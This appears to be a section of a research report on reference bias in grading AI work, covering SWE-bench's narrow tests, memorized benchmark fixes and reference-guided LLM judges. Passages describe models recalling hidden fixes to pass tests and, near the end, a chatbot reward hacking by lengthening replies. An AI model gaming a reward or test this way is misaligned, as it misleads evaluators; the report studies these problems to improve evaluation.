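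Some answers will still need a human marker, and disagreement between judges can help find them. When Yeadon and colleagues ranked answers to the school and textbook questions by how widely the five blind marks differed, the top fifth contained 59% of the committee's total error. If people marked those answers instead, the committee's average error on the answers it still marked would fall from 0.127 to 0.065. The method worked much less well on the university exams, and on essays it did worse than choosing at random. It cannot find a right answer that every judge rejects, because five zeros show no disagreement. A school could catch some of these by having a person check a random sample of the zeros, or by letting students appeal.

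## SWE-bench: tests written around one bug fix

In the cases so far, a grader compared a text or a number with a stored one. Graders of computer programs usually run the program instead, so programs written in quite different ways can pass the same tests. But tests written with one solution in mind can still have reference bias, because they can easily check for details that other correct solutions don't share. This happened in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of how well AI systems fix real bugs.

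### How a merged fix becomes the reference

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report faults in posts called issues. Developers propose code changes, called pull requests, which a project's maintainers merge if they approve. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, who released SWE-bench in 2023, collected merged pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that resolved an issue and added or changed tests.

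*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how each task works. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and returns a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests hidden from the model. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes both groups.

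The original fix is the reference. The grader never compares a patch with it, but it affects the grade through the fail-to-pass tests. Developers usually write these tests alongside the fix, when they know the names and return values of its new functions. This is harmless within the project, where the tests only have to check that one fix works and keeps working. But SWE-bench uses the same tests to grade patches from systems that have read the issue without seeing the fix.

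OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports the first large check of these tests. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers for each. In 61.1% of tasks, at least one of the three judged that the tests could reject valid fixes. This is probably an overestimate, as OpenAI acknowledged, because a single objection was enough to count a task.

One of the rejected tasks came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether he was missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting. The hidden test requires the program to show a warning in the exact words they agreed on while discussing the fix, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

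OpenAI discarded the tasks that drew serious objections and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of the rise came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks were close to impossible.

### A working fix with the wrong name

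Verified became the standard measure of AI coding, but by early 2026 the best scores were rising slowly. OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The results appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026):

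| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

Narrow tests enforce details of the original fix that the task does not specify. Wide tests check for functionality that the task description leaves out. In one wide example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs but the task described only one, so models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two. Only the 35.5% figure, for narrow tests, measures the fault this report covers, because a narrow test rejects a model that did the whole task in another way.

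OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A Python programmer can write `a: str = None`, where `str` means that `a` should hold text and `None` leaves it empty at first. A user complained that pyreverse ignored the `str` and asked for the diagram to show something like "a : String".

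The developer who fixed this issue put some of the new code in a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file begins by importing that function. Suppose a model writes a working fix but calls its helper `read_type_hint`, or adds the code to an existing function. Python cannot find `get_annotation` when it loads the test file, so it stops with an error before running any of the tests. The benchmark then marks the fix as failed without checking whether the diagram is right. The issue does not mention the name, so a model can pass only by choosing the same name or by already knowing it.

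The 49 tasks with narrow tests make up about 10% of the 500 in Verified. The 35.5% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, and narrow tests are one cause of failure. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also notes that a sample chosen by failure can show how tests go wrong but not how often. Some of the other 362 tasks may also have narrow tests whose details o3 happened to match, so 10% is closer to a minimum. Outsiders can't check the count because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

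Brand and Denain had made a lower estimate in 2025. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve and found 14 of the 40 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of all Verified tasks had faulty tests or descriptions.

### Giving failed patches a second chance

If narrow tests reject working fixes, some of the patches that failed should pass looser tests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried this on SWE-bench Verified in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They first had two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests without the original fix. The judges decided whether the tests would pass every reasonable correct fix by a competent developer who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. On tasks that people or earlier results had already classified, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the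 sound ones. These were clear cases, so the judges probably do worse on doubtful ones.

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. The figure is higher than OpenAI's partly because it includes many wide tests. The judges also flagged a task if any reasonable fix would fail, even if most developers would make the choice the test requires.

Aggarwal and Hu then collected 2,186 failed patches for the flagged tasks from the 30 best public submissions. All of these patches had failed at least one fail-to-pass test and broken nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to loosen only what the description left open. A rewritten test still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the original fix and the patches that had passed before. Under the new tests, 61% of the failed patches passed. Three of the tasks show why:

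| Request in the issue | Original test | A fix that failed | Failed patches that passed the loosened test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login form should again limit the length of a username in its HTML | The program must store the limit as the integer 255 | Stores the text "255", which produces the same HTML | 22 of 23 |
| An administration page should show stored data as valid JSON, a common data format | Must also display a value that cannot be stored as JSON | Uses the method proposed in the issue | 20 of 20 |
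| Pylint should follow a standard that puts data under `~/.local/share/` | Data must go in the cache folder | Uses the folder named in the issue | 30 of 30 |

Not all of the 61% are correct fixes, because a looser test also accepts more wrong patches. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. They therefore treat their corrected scores as upper limits. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so its rewritten tests are not independent evidence that the flags were right.

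If every newly passing patch counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median gain of 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points. Because the gains differ, 28 of the 30 would change places in the ranking. Atlassian's system would gain 54 tasks and rise from joint sixth to second, while the JoyCode system would gain 33 and drop from joint 14th to 24th.

### The successor had the same fault

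OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with harder tasks in several programming languages. According to Scale Labs, Pro's developers tried to prevent unfair tests by having human experts add context and clarify the requirements when an issue was too vague. Each task description also has a section on interfaces, which can give the names that the tests use.

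Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 (27.4% of all 731) as broken. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and marked 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

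The four types of fault were overly strict tests (its new name for narrow ones), descriptions that omitted requirements, descriptions that misled the model, and tests that checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description, which called for one space in the output when the hidden test passed only with two.

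Probably 10% to 25% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty because their tests are too strict. For about 69 tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was that the tests checked too little, which leaves at most 180 tasks, or 25%, with overly strict tests as the main fault. The lower figure comes from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repaired version of Pro that another team published in 2026. According to Aggarwal and Hu, this team revised 75 tasks, about 10%, because their tests were too narrow. The team worked from faults others had reported, so it probably missed some. Aggarwal and Hu's own judges flagged 35% of Pro, but the two had no set of sound Pro tasks on which to measure the judges' false alarms.

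Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes overly strict tests as the most common problem in OpenAI's audit. Faros sells a tool that scores patches with an LLM judge and a checklist, so it has an interest in finding fault with tests. But its own data suggest that the tests aren't to blame for most failures. Faros had an LLM sort 152 patches that its judge had scored highly but that failed SWE-Bench Pro's tests. The LLM classed 23% as working fixes with a different design from the original, 47% as near misses with the right idea but a mistake such as a broken import, and about a fifth as poor patches that the judge had overrated.

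### What a model gains by remembering the fix

Narrow tests also favour models that have seen the original fix. SWE-bench's projects are public, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen both the bug and its fix during training. Remembering the fix gives little advantage on a sound test to a model that could have fixed the bug anyway, but it helps even that model pass a narrow test, which requires a detail that the issue leaves out.

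Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's tasks have narrow tests. One model fixes the bug in 90% of these tasks but matches the hidden detail in only a third of its fixes, so it passes 30% of the tasks. A second model is no better at fixing bugs but has memorized every hidden detail, so it passes 90%. The second model scores 6 points higher on the whole benchmark ($0.1 \times 0.6$). The best score on Verified also rose 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

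OpenAI found signs of this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django's release notes for version 4.1 do describe it.

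To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of one change when told only the task's identifier. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

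This shows that the models remembered some of the fixes, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI states that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but its post gives only examples, not a figure. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the rest. A system that passes a flagged task may have remembered the detail, guessed it or worked it out from the surrounding code, and their data don't show which. Memory also makes narrow tests harder to notice, because auditors tend to look for tasks that strong models fail.

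Memorization affects Pro too. OpenAI found that it was less common in Pro than in Verified and that no model could reproduce a whole fix. But Ganhotra notes that by spring 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were adding footnotes about possible memorization to their Pro scores.

### Tests that accept too much

Loosening every strict test would be a poor solution, because many of the tests are already too loose. Soon after OpenAI recommended Pro, an independent reviewer audited 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks with help from Claude and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, the patch was supposed to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so a patch that still required one would pass.

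OpenAI's audit found this fault less often. It was the problem its engineers named most often in 9.4% of Pro tasks, and its agents named it in 4.1%. The difference may come from how OpenAI chose the tasks, because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task with lenient tests produces few failures. The two audits may also have used different standards for how much a test should check.

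Studies of Verified and the original SWE-bench also found wrong patches that passed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of the patches from a GPT-4 system were wrong but passed the tests, and another in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to Verified to catch such patches, and these rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed before, about 20%.

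However, added tests can also reject correct fixes that differ from the original. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some depended on particular behaviour of the original fix. The team revised or removed those tests before counting the rejections. Loosening a test can instead let wrong fixes pass. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened test for pylint's data folder accepts the folder named in the issue, but it would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. As in exam marking, reducing false rejections can increase false acceptances, and vice versa, so a repaired test has to be checked for both.

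### Repairing the tasks

The most direct repair is to test only behaviour that a user can observe. For the login form, Aggarwal and Hu's loosened test checks that the finished HTML contains the limit of 255, regardless of whether the program stores the limit as a number or as text. Unlike a longer list of reference patches, such a test covers every fix that produces the right page, including fixes that nobody has thought of.

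Some details, such as the wording of an error message, have no single right answer. A benchmark can handle these by stating every tested detail in the task description. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) took this approach with Pro's 731 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. If a hidden test checks a behaviour that the original fix added, the description must state the behaviour but not how the fix achieves it. In one task, two systems followed the description and reported an app's name as `Sample.app`, but the test passed only for `Sample`. The repaired description states that the ending `.app` should be removed.

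Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose main fault was a requirement missing from the description. They repaired 119 and discarded 22. They discarded a task if its test checked how the original developer had written the code, because stating this in the description would give the solution away. The descriptions of another 22 tasks already revealed details of the tests or the solution. A more detailed description makes grading fairer, but it can make the task easier and less like a real bug report.

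Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them had unfair tests. Just over half had faults in the grading software or its setup, such as a script that ran the whole project's tests when only a few mattered.

The third repair is human review that goes beyond reading the tests. The developers who screened the original SWE-bench read the tests and judged whether they were fair, but narrow tests still got through. A test can look reasonable until someone writes a different fix and sees it fail. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, write a solution from the repaired description. They kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

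One engineer's solution is a useful but weak check on whether a test is fair. If the test rejects half of all valid fixes, one engineer's valid fix still has a 50% chance of passing. The chance that five engineers' independent fixes all pass is about 3%. Collecting that many solutions would take a lot of labor, since the review of V2 took 23 engineers 404 hours with only one solution per repair. Models could supply more solutions cheaply, but models that have memorized the original fix would pass a narrow test and make it look fair.

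Human reviewers also disagree about what a good fix is. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked project maintainers whether they would merge various patches (METR, 2026). They would have merged only 68% of the original fixes, all of which maintainers had already accepted. So one reviewer's verdict can be as arbitrary as a narrow test.

Developers can also write new tasks from scratch, as the data company Datacurve did for DeepSWE, which replaced Pro in a widely used ranking of coding agents in June 2026. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had an LLM score each benchmark's tests for several qualities, including whether they avoid checking one particular implementation. Of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, 110 passed, compared with 461 of Pro's 731. But *TestJack* (2026), which generated additional tests for DeepSWE, found that 29 of the 113 task descriptions omitted at least one requirement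 that the new tests checked and that most otherwise successful models had skipped. DeepSWE's own tests can be fair to these models because they don't check those requirements. Anyone who wants stricter tests will have to decide what each description meant and add the missing requirements to it.

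## Chat answers: judges told to compare with a reference

People ask chat assistants for advice, summaries, poems and plans. Many of these requests have good answers that share little wording or even content, so a single reference should cover a smaller share of them than in any of the earlier cases. Yet Shi and colleagues, whose two prompts came up at the start, found that giving LLM judges a reference made them agree with people more often and improved the models trained with them. Their study is the strongest case for references in open-ended tasks. The size of the gain depends on which requests they included, how strong the judge was and how it was prompted to use the reference.

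### Choosing the better of two answers

Each test item consists of an instruction, two answers and a label for the answer that people preferred. The judge must pick one of the two, so guessing would be right half the time. Judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position, so Shi and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped and averaged the results. They used 1,385 pairs from five datasets:

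| Dataset | Pairs | Content |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 100 | Pairs in which one answer is objectively better at following the instruction |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 319 | Pairs in which the worse answer has a surface appeal, such as a livelier tone |
| MT-Bench | 200 | Answers to requests for writing, role-play, mathematics, code and other tasks |
| InstruSum | 411 | Summaries written to a specific instruction, for example on length or focus |
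| HREF | 355 | Everyday tasks such as classifying, extracting and rewriting text |

The last dataset comes from *HREF* (2024), an earlier study that collected 4,258 human-written instructions. It found that showing a judge a human-written response raised the judge's agreement with human raters by up to 3.2%.

The judges in Shi and colleagues' main experiment were 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o, which is more capable than any of them, wrote the references.

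With the reference-free prompt, the judge checks whether an answer follows the instruction, has its facts right and is brief. RefEval keeps those criteria, adds the reference as a guide for checking facts, and discourages content that goes beyond it. With RefMatch, the judge decides only which answer is more similar to the reference, though shared words or formatting don't count as a match if the answer fails to follow the instruction.

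The table shows the average accuracy of the 11 judges, in percent. The two "added" columns are for older prompts, from LLMBar and HREF, that include a reference but explain less about how to use it.

| Dataset | No reference | Added (LLMBar) | Added (HREF) | RefMatch | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 83.4 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 67.8 | 66.3 | 62.3 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
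| MT-Bench | 70.9 | 74.5 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| InstruSum | 71.0 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| HREF | 75.4 | 72.8 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 82.7 |
| Average | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 77.7 | 79.1 |

Adding a reference barely helped by itself, and the wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the reference did. A variant called RefEval-Rules, which gave the judges the same references with a more general set of rules, averaged only 75.2%. Shi and colleagues report a gain of 6.8 points for RefEval, but they measure it from an older reference-free prompt that scored 72.3%. Their own reference-free prompt scored 1.4 points higher than the older one, so the reference and the instructions about it account for the other 5.4 points.

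Weak judges gained most from RefEval. The accuracy of Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while that of Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and that of Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. Similarly, in exam marking, a reference helped a judge most on the finance questions it could not answer itself.

References also raised agreement between any two judges, from 76.6% of pairs without a reference to 81.4% with RefEval. This adds little to the accuracy figures, because more accurate judges will also agree more often. If their errors were independent, two judges who are each right 73.7% of the time would agree on about 61% of pairs, and two who are each right 79.1% of the time would agree on about 67%. That 6-point rise is close to the one Shi and colleagues observed. Agreement also cannot reveal reference bias, as the Kiswahili answer key showed.

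### Likeness as a guide to quality

RefMatch judges were right 77.7% of the time, although they were asked about similarity to the reference, not quality. So on these datasets, similarity to a strong model's answer predicts which answer people prefer, but the similarity has to be in content. On the adversarial pairs, where the worse answer is superficially attractive, HREF's prompt scored 62.3%, compared with 74.1% for RefMatch, which has a rule against surface matches.

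The choice of data probably makes similarity to the reference look like a better measure of quality than it is. Shi and colleagues left out HREF's brainstorming and open questions, partly because these tasks are more subjective, but they also have the largest number of valid answers. In 193 of the 355 HREF pairs they kept, the judge compares classifications, extracted facts or answers to questions about a given text, which usually have few correct outputs. For InstruSum, they kept only the pairs on which all annotators agreed. These choices make the human labels more reliable, but they also remove many of the cases in which two good answers differ.

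The choice of judges helps too, because GPT-4o knew things that the 11 judges did not. To see what likeness contributes without that advantage, one can look at GPT-4o judging with references it wrote itself:

| Dataset | No reference | RefMatch | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 96.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 85.4 | 84.2 | 88.9 |
| MT-Bench | 78.8 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| InstruSum | 81.0 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
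| HREF | 92.8 | 88.8 | 90.7 |
| Average | 86.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |

Asking GPT-4o which answer was more like its own (RefMatch) made it less accurate on four of the five datasets. On HREF, its accuracy fell by 4 points, or about 14 pairs. With RefEval, which keeps quality as the main question, accuracy rose slightly on average but fell by 2 points on HREF. GPT-4o already knew most of what was in the reference, so the drop with RefMatch is probably a fair estimate of how much judging by likeness lowers accuracy.

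Better references can still help a strong judge. Shi and colleagues had an expert improve 23 of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial pairs, and GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more correct out of 319 pairs. But all 23 references were for pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so editing them could hardly lower its score. The result therefore doesn't show how much human references would help in general.

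### When people prefer the more distant answer

Average accuracy cannot show how often a better answer loses because it differs from the reference. Suppose that people prefer the answer closer to the reference in a share $q$ of pairs. If a judge is right in a share $a_{near}$ of those pairs and in a share $a_{far}$ of the others, its accuracy is

$$A = q\,a_{near} + (1-q)\,a_{far}$$

A judge that perfectly measured similarity to the reference, and nothing else, would be right on every pair of the first kind and wrong on every pair of the second, so its accuracy would equal $q$. The next table gives an invented example with $q = 75\%$.

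| Judge | Closer answer is better (75% of pairs) | More distant answer is better (25%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Reference, first possibility | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Reference, second possibility | 92% | 40% | 79% |

The overall figures are close to Shi and colleagues' averages for their reference-free prompt and RefEval. Their results could mean that the reference helps the judge with every kind of answer, or that the judge does worse than chance with it whenever the better answer is the unusual one.

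A test could separate the two by reporting the judge's accuracy on only the pairs in which people preferred the answer further from the reference. Researchers would need to measure distance with a tool other than the judge and use labels from raters who never saw the reference, since it might influence them too. They would also have to run the judge on the same pairs without a reference, because any judge may struggle when the unusual answer is better. The most useful number would be how often adding the reference turns a right verdict into a wrong one. Bawden and colleagues counted such reversals for BLEU in translation.

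*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's own answers to the MT-Bench requests as references and counted the answer with the higher BERTScore against the reference as the winner. It then grouped the pairs by how similar the answers were to the reference. When similarity was high, this method predicted human preference better than a reference-free GPT-4 judge did. As similarity fell, the method became much less accurate, while the judge stayed about as accurate. This shows where a reference stops being reliable, but the groups mix pairs in which people preferred the answer closer to the reference with pairs in which they preferred the other.

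Zhang and colleagues also compared whole tasks. People wrote the references for the first four tasks below, and GPT-4 wrote them for the two chat datasets. The last column divides GPT-4's agreement with human ratings when it had the reference by its agreement without one, so a figure below 1 means that agreement was lower with the reference.

| Task | Average likeness of answers to the reference (BERTScore) | Agreement with reference ÷ without |
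|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65.1 | 1.20 |
| Describing data in words | 59.1 | 0.98 |
| Summaries | 23.5 | 1.02 |
| Story endings | 12.9 | 0.74 |
| Chat (MT-Bench) | 25.0 | 1.00 |
| Chat (AlpacaFarm) | 13.0 | 0.95 |

The reference helped judges most in translation, where answers closely resemble it, and hurt their grading most on story endings, where answers hardly resemble it. A story can end in countless ways, so a judge can learn almost nothing about an ending's quality by comparing it with someone else's. For a smaller judge that the researchers had trained for grading, Kendall's $\tau$ with the human ratings of the endings fell from 0.26 to 0.09 when the judge was given a human-written ending as a reference. Six tasks are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in more than the variety of their valid answers.

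One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how a reference can mislead a judge. Two assistants were asked to assign the words "happy" and "joyful" to the correct word group. The first answered "Happy -> Emotions" and the second answered "Emotions", which people preferred because it covers both words. The reference answer was that the two words belong to the group of synonyms. Given this reference, GPT-4 criticized both answers for not mentioning synonyms and chose the first. It had also chosen the first without a reference, so the reference did not cause the wrong verdict, but it did lead GPT-4 to apply an irrelevant standard in place of a reasonable one.

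### Voting over several references

One remedy is to use more references, and Shi and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, which they call voting, the judge compares the two answers once for each reference, and the answer preferred most often wins. The references came from five models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. With RefEval, the average accuracy of the 11 judges rose from 81.4% with one reference to 81.8% with two, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five.

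So four extra references gained 0.9 points, but the last two added only 0.1, and returns fall quickly with BLEU too. One reason may be that strong models tend to write similar answers, just as a second translator tends to share the first one's habits. Another may be the voting, because a valid alternative that resembles only one of five references will probably lose four comparisons to one. Voting therefore favours the answer closest to what most models would write, while a grader with good coverage would accept an answer close to any one reference.

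The second way puts three references into one prompt. In one version, the judge picks the answer that is more similar to the three as a whole. In the other, it looks for the best match with any single reference, which is closer to the idea of measuring distance to the nearest correct answer. On the four datasets in this comparison, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy | On the adversarial pairs |
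|---|---|---|
| RefMatch, one reference | 77.0 | 74.1 |
| RefMatch, voting | 77.9 | 74.8 |
| Three in one prompt, overall likeness | 76.2 | 67.4 |
| Three in one prompt, best single match | 74.8 | 68.1 |

Judges given three references in one prompt did worse than judges given one, and the version that should have been fairest to unusual answers did worst. Most of the loss came on the adversarial pairs. The likely cause is that the prompt lacks RefMatch's rule that surface likeness does not count, so the judges may have matched tone and formatting. The experiment does not show that matching the nearest reference is a bad idea. Testing that would require repeating the comparison with the same rules in both prompts.

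### A reference made from the answer itself

*RevisEval* creates a new reference for each answer. A language model revises the answer to follow the instruction better, or leaves it unchanged if it is already good enough, and the judge uses the result as the reference. If an answer takes an unusual but sound approach, its reference should take the same approach, and the two should differ mostly in the faults that the revision corrected.

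For a pair of answers, the model revises one of them, chosen at random, using the other as a source of ideas that may or may not be good. This is a compromise, because when Zhang and colleagues told the model to merge the two answers, the result lacked logical consistency, and when they had it revise each one separately, each revision gave an advantage to the answer it came from. Choosing at random evens out that advantage over many pairs but doesn't remove it from any single pair.

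In the example above, the revised reference was simply "Emotions", and the judge picked the answer that people preferred. GPT-4's accuracy on three datasets of answer pairs was as follows, with GPT-4 also writing the references:

| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 |
| Fixed, GPT-4's own answer | 81.5 | 67.7 | 79.9 |
| Revised from the answers | 83.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 |

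The fixed reference lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on AlpacaFarm, whose requests are diverse and open-ended, while the revised one raised it by 2. On LLMBar, the fixed reference was slightly better, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its instructions having a single ideal response. Revising the reference requires a second call to the model, but the extra computation alone does not explain the gain. When GPT-4 judged each pair three times without a reference and took the majority verdict, it was still less accurate on all three datasets than with one revised reference.

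Story endings show most clearly why a tailored reference differs from a longer list. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with DIV-REF, which asks a language model to paraphrase a human reference ten times and averages the scores. They measured the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Reference | Story endings | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
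| None | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| One, by a person | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Ten paraphrases of it | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Revised from the answer | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Ten paraphrases worked best for summaries, since good summaries of the same article share much of their content. They helped little with stories, because ten versions of one ending still leave out every other ending. Only the revised reference did better than no reference on both tasks.

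A reference made by revising the answer may copy its mistakes and lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. To check for this on LLMBar, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the correctness of the answers and their revisions from 1 to 5. The answers averaged about 3.2 and the revisions 4.75. But the reviser can correct only the errors it detects. On a benchmark of factual and logical errors, revised references raised GPT-4 Turbo's overall accuracy from 52.6% to 63.7% but lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 69.6% to 64.3%. When a question has one right answer, a reference from someone who knows that answer is safer.

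### Training with a reference-guided judge

Shi and colleagues next used their judges to train two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions for about $40. The researchers first trained the small models to reproduce these references, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

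To make training pairs, each model wrote five answers to an instruction, then judged all ten possible pairings with the reference in view. The answers with the best and worst average results became the training pair. For comparison, the researchers repeated the second stage with four other ways of ranking the answers: the same model judging without a reference, ROUGE (a relative of BLEU), BERTScore, and ArmoRM, a separate model trained to score answers.

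Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, then measured the results. In both, a strong language model compares each answer with one by GPT-4, and a higher score means the trained model's answers won more often.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, ranked by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
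| Then DPO, ranked by BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO, judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judge with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, ranked by ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

RefEval beat the reference-free judge in all four columns, by 5.6, 4.9, 4.9 and 2.3 points, though the last gain is within the margin of error. The two automatic measures of similarity to the reference did worse than the reference-free judge, so the benefit comes from a judge that can use the reference to check an answer, not from closeness to the reference as such.

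The gains also varied by type of request. Shi and colleagues sorted the benchmark instructions into four types and found substantial improvement on coding and mathematics for both models. On creative tasks, the improvement was considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen. Coding and mathematics are the types with the fewest valid answers, so these results fit the pattern in the tasks Zhang and colleagues compared.

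Shi and colleagues did not measure whether training made the models' answers less varied, and a win rate against GPT-4 cannot show this. A model that learned to answer every request for advice the way DeepSeek-V3 does might score higher than one that kept several good approaches. Fine-tuning alone could make answers somewhat less varied, because it trains the model only to reproduce one answer per instruction.

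The second stage has a partial safeguard, since only the best and worst of the five answers affect the training. If one of the five is bad, it will usually come last, and a valid alternative in the middle isn't penalized. But if all five are sound, which should happen more often as the model improves, the one that differs most from the reference may well come last, and training then makes the model less likely to produce it. To test for this effect, researchers could sample many answers to the same request from the fine-tuned model and from the two models trained further, one with a reference and one without, and count the distinct approaches from each.

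### The reference as an answer to beat

A grader can also use a reference without rewarding likeness to it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a companion chatbot to respond with empathy, a task in which a reply that comforts one person may strike another as intrusive. For each conversation, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies and score them from 1 to 5, and they chose one that scored 3 as the reference. The chatbot earned a reward of 1 if a judge rated its reply above the reference, and 0 otherwise. With $S$ as the set of all ideal replies to a message, $y$ as the chatbot's reply and $r$ as the reference, the reward is

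$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(y \in S) > p(r \in S) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The judge estimates how likely the reply and the reference each are to belong to the set of ideal replies, not how similar they are. A good reply in a completely different style can therefore earn full reward, while a copy of the reference earns none. A mediocre reference makes it easier for valid alternatives to earn reward, because they only have to be better than average. If the reference were excellent, an equally good alternative would often get 0.

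The researchers also tested whether comparison with a reference makes a reward harder to exploit. They first trained the chatbot directly on numerical scores from WorldPM, a reward model. After about 3,000 training samples, reward hacking began, meaning the score rose but the quality it was supposed to measure did not. The chatbot's replies quickly grew longer, because the better reply in WorldPM's training examples was usually the longer one. In a second run, the reward was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the reply was better than a fixed reference. Reward hacking began at about 4,000 samples, and the reward rose more smoothly until then.

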